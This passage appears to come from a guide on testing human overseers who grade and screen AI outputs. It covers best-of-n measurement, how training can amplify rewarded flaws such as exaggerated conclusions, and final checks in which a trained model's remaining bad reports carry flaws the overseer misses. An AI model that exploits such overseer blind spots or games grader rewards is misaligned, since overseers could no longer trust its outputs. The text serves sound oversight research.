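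3. **Measure the expert grade of the overseer's choice among 1, 4, 16 and 64 outputs.** Experts need to grade only the chosen outputs, so 50 tasks require at most 200 expert grades per overseer. If the change in grade between 16 and 64 outputs has a standard deviation of one grade across tasks, its 95% interval is about 0.28 grades either side. The overseer, however, has to judge 3,200 outputs. At 20 minutes each, that would take a person over 1,000 hours, so people should choose from smaller sets or use a reward model trained on their grades. A good result with 64 outputs doesn't guarantee one with 1,000.

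4. **Compare the scores of different kinds of flawed work before training.** If the average draft gets a 3.2 from overseers and drafts that exaggerate their conclusions get a 3.9, training will probably produce more exaggeration. A flaw can score below the best honest work and still become more common.

5. **Retest on new outputs during and after training.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that accuracy on the original outputs guarantees little once training has changed what the model produces. If the overseer's grades keep rising while experts' grades level off or fall, it is time to stop or collect new grades. Track each kind of failure separately, since the robot's success rate alone would have looked fine.

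Best-of-n selection only approximates training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it with up to 2,048 summaries and found that it gave similar quality to reinforcement learning when both reached the same average reward. The results from Malik and colleagues are less encouraging, so a good best-of-n result is a reason to try a short training run but shouldn't replace it.

### When the job is to catch the worst outputs

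Oversight also has to stop dangerous outputs from reaching users, and this depends on how well the overseer ranks the worst outputs. Vera does this better than Karl, which reverses their order on the best outputs. If a hospital blocks the 5% of reports that its overseer ranks lowest, Vera blocks exactly the worst 5%. Karl, who chooses almost perfectly among the best reports, lets all of those through and blocks the next-worst 5% instead.

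An overseer who will do both jobs therefore needs two scores, one for the quality of what they select and one for the share of seriously flawed work they let through. A very good score on either shouldn't make up for a poor one on the other.

But training changes which bad outputs a final check has to catch. If Vera's grades train the AI and she also checks its reports before release, most of the obviously bad reports will already be gone, and the bad reports that remain will tend to have flaws she doesn't notice. A test on the untrained model's worst reports would then overstate how much she catches. The experimenter should test the final check on outputs from the trained model, and the hospital should have someone whose grades were not used in training do the final check.
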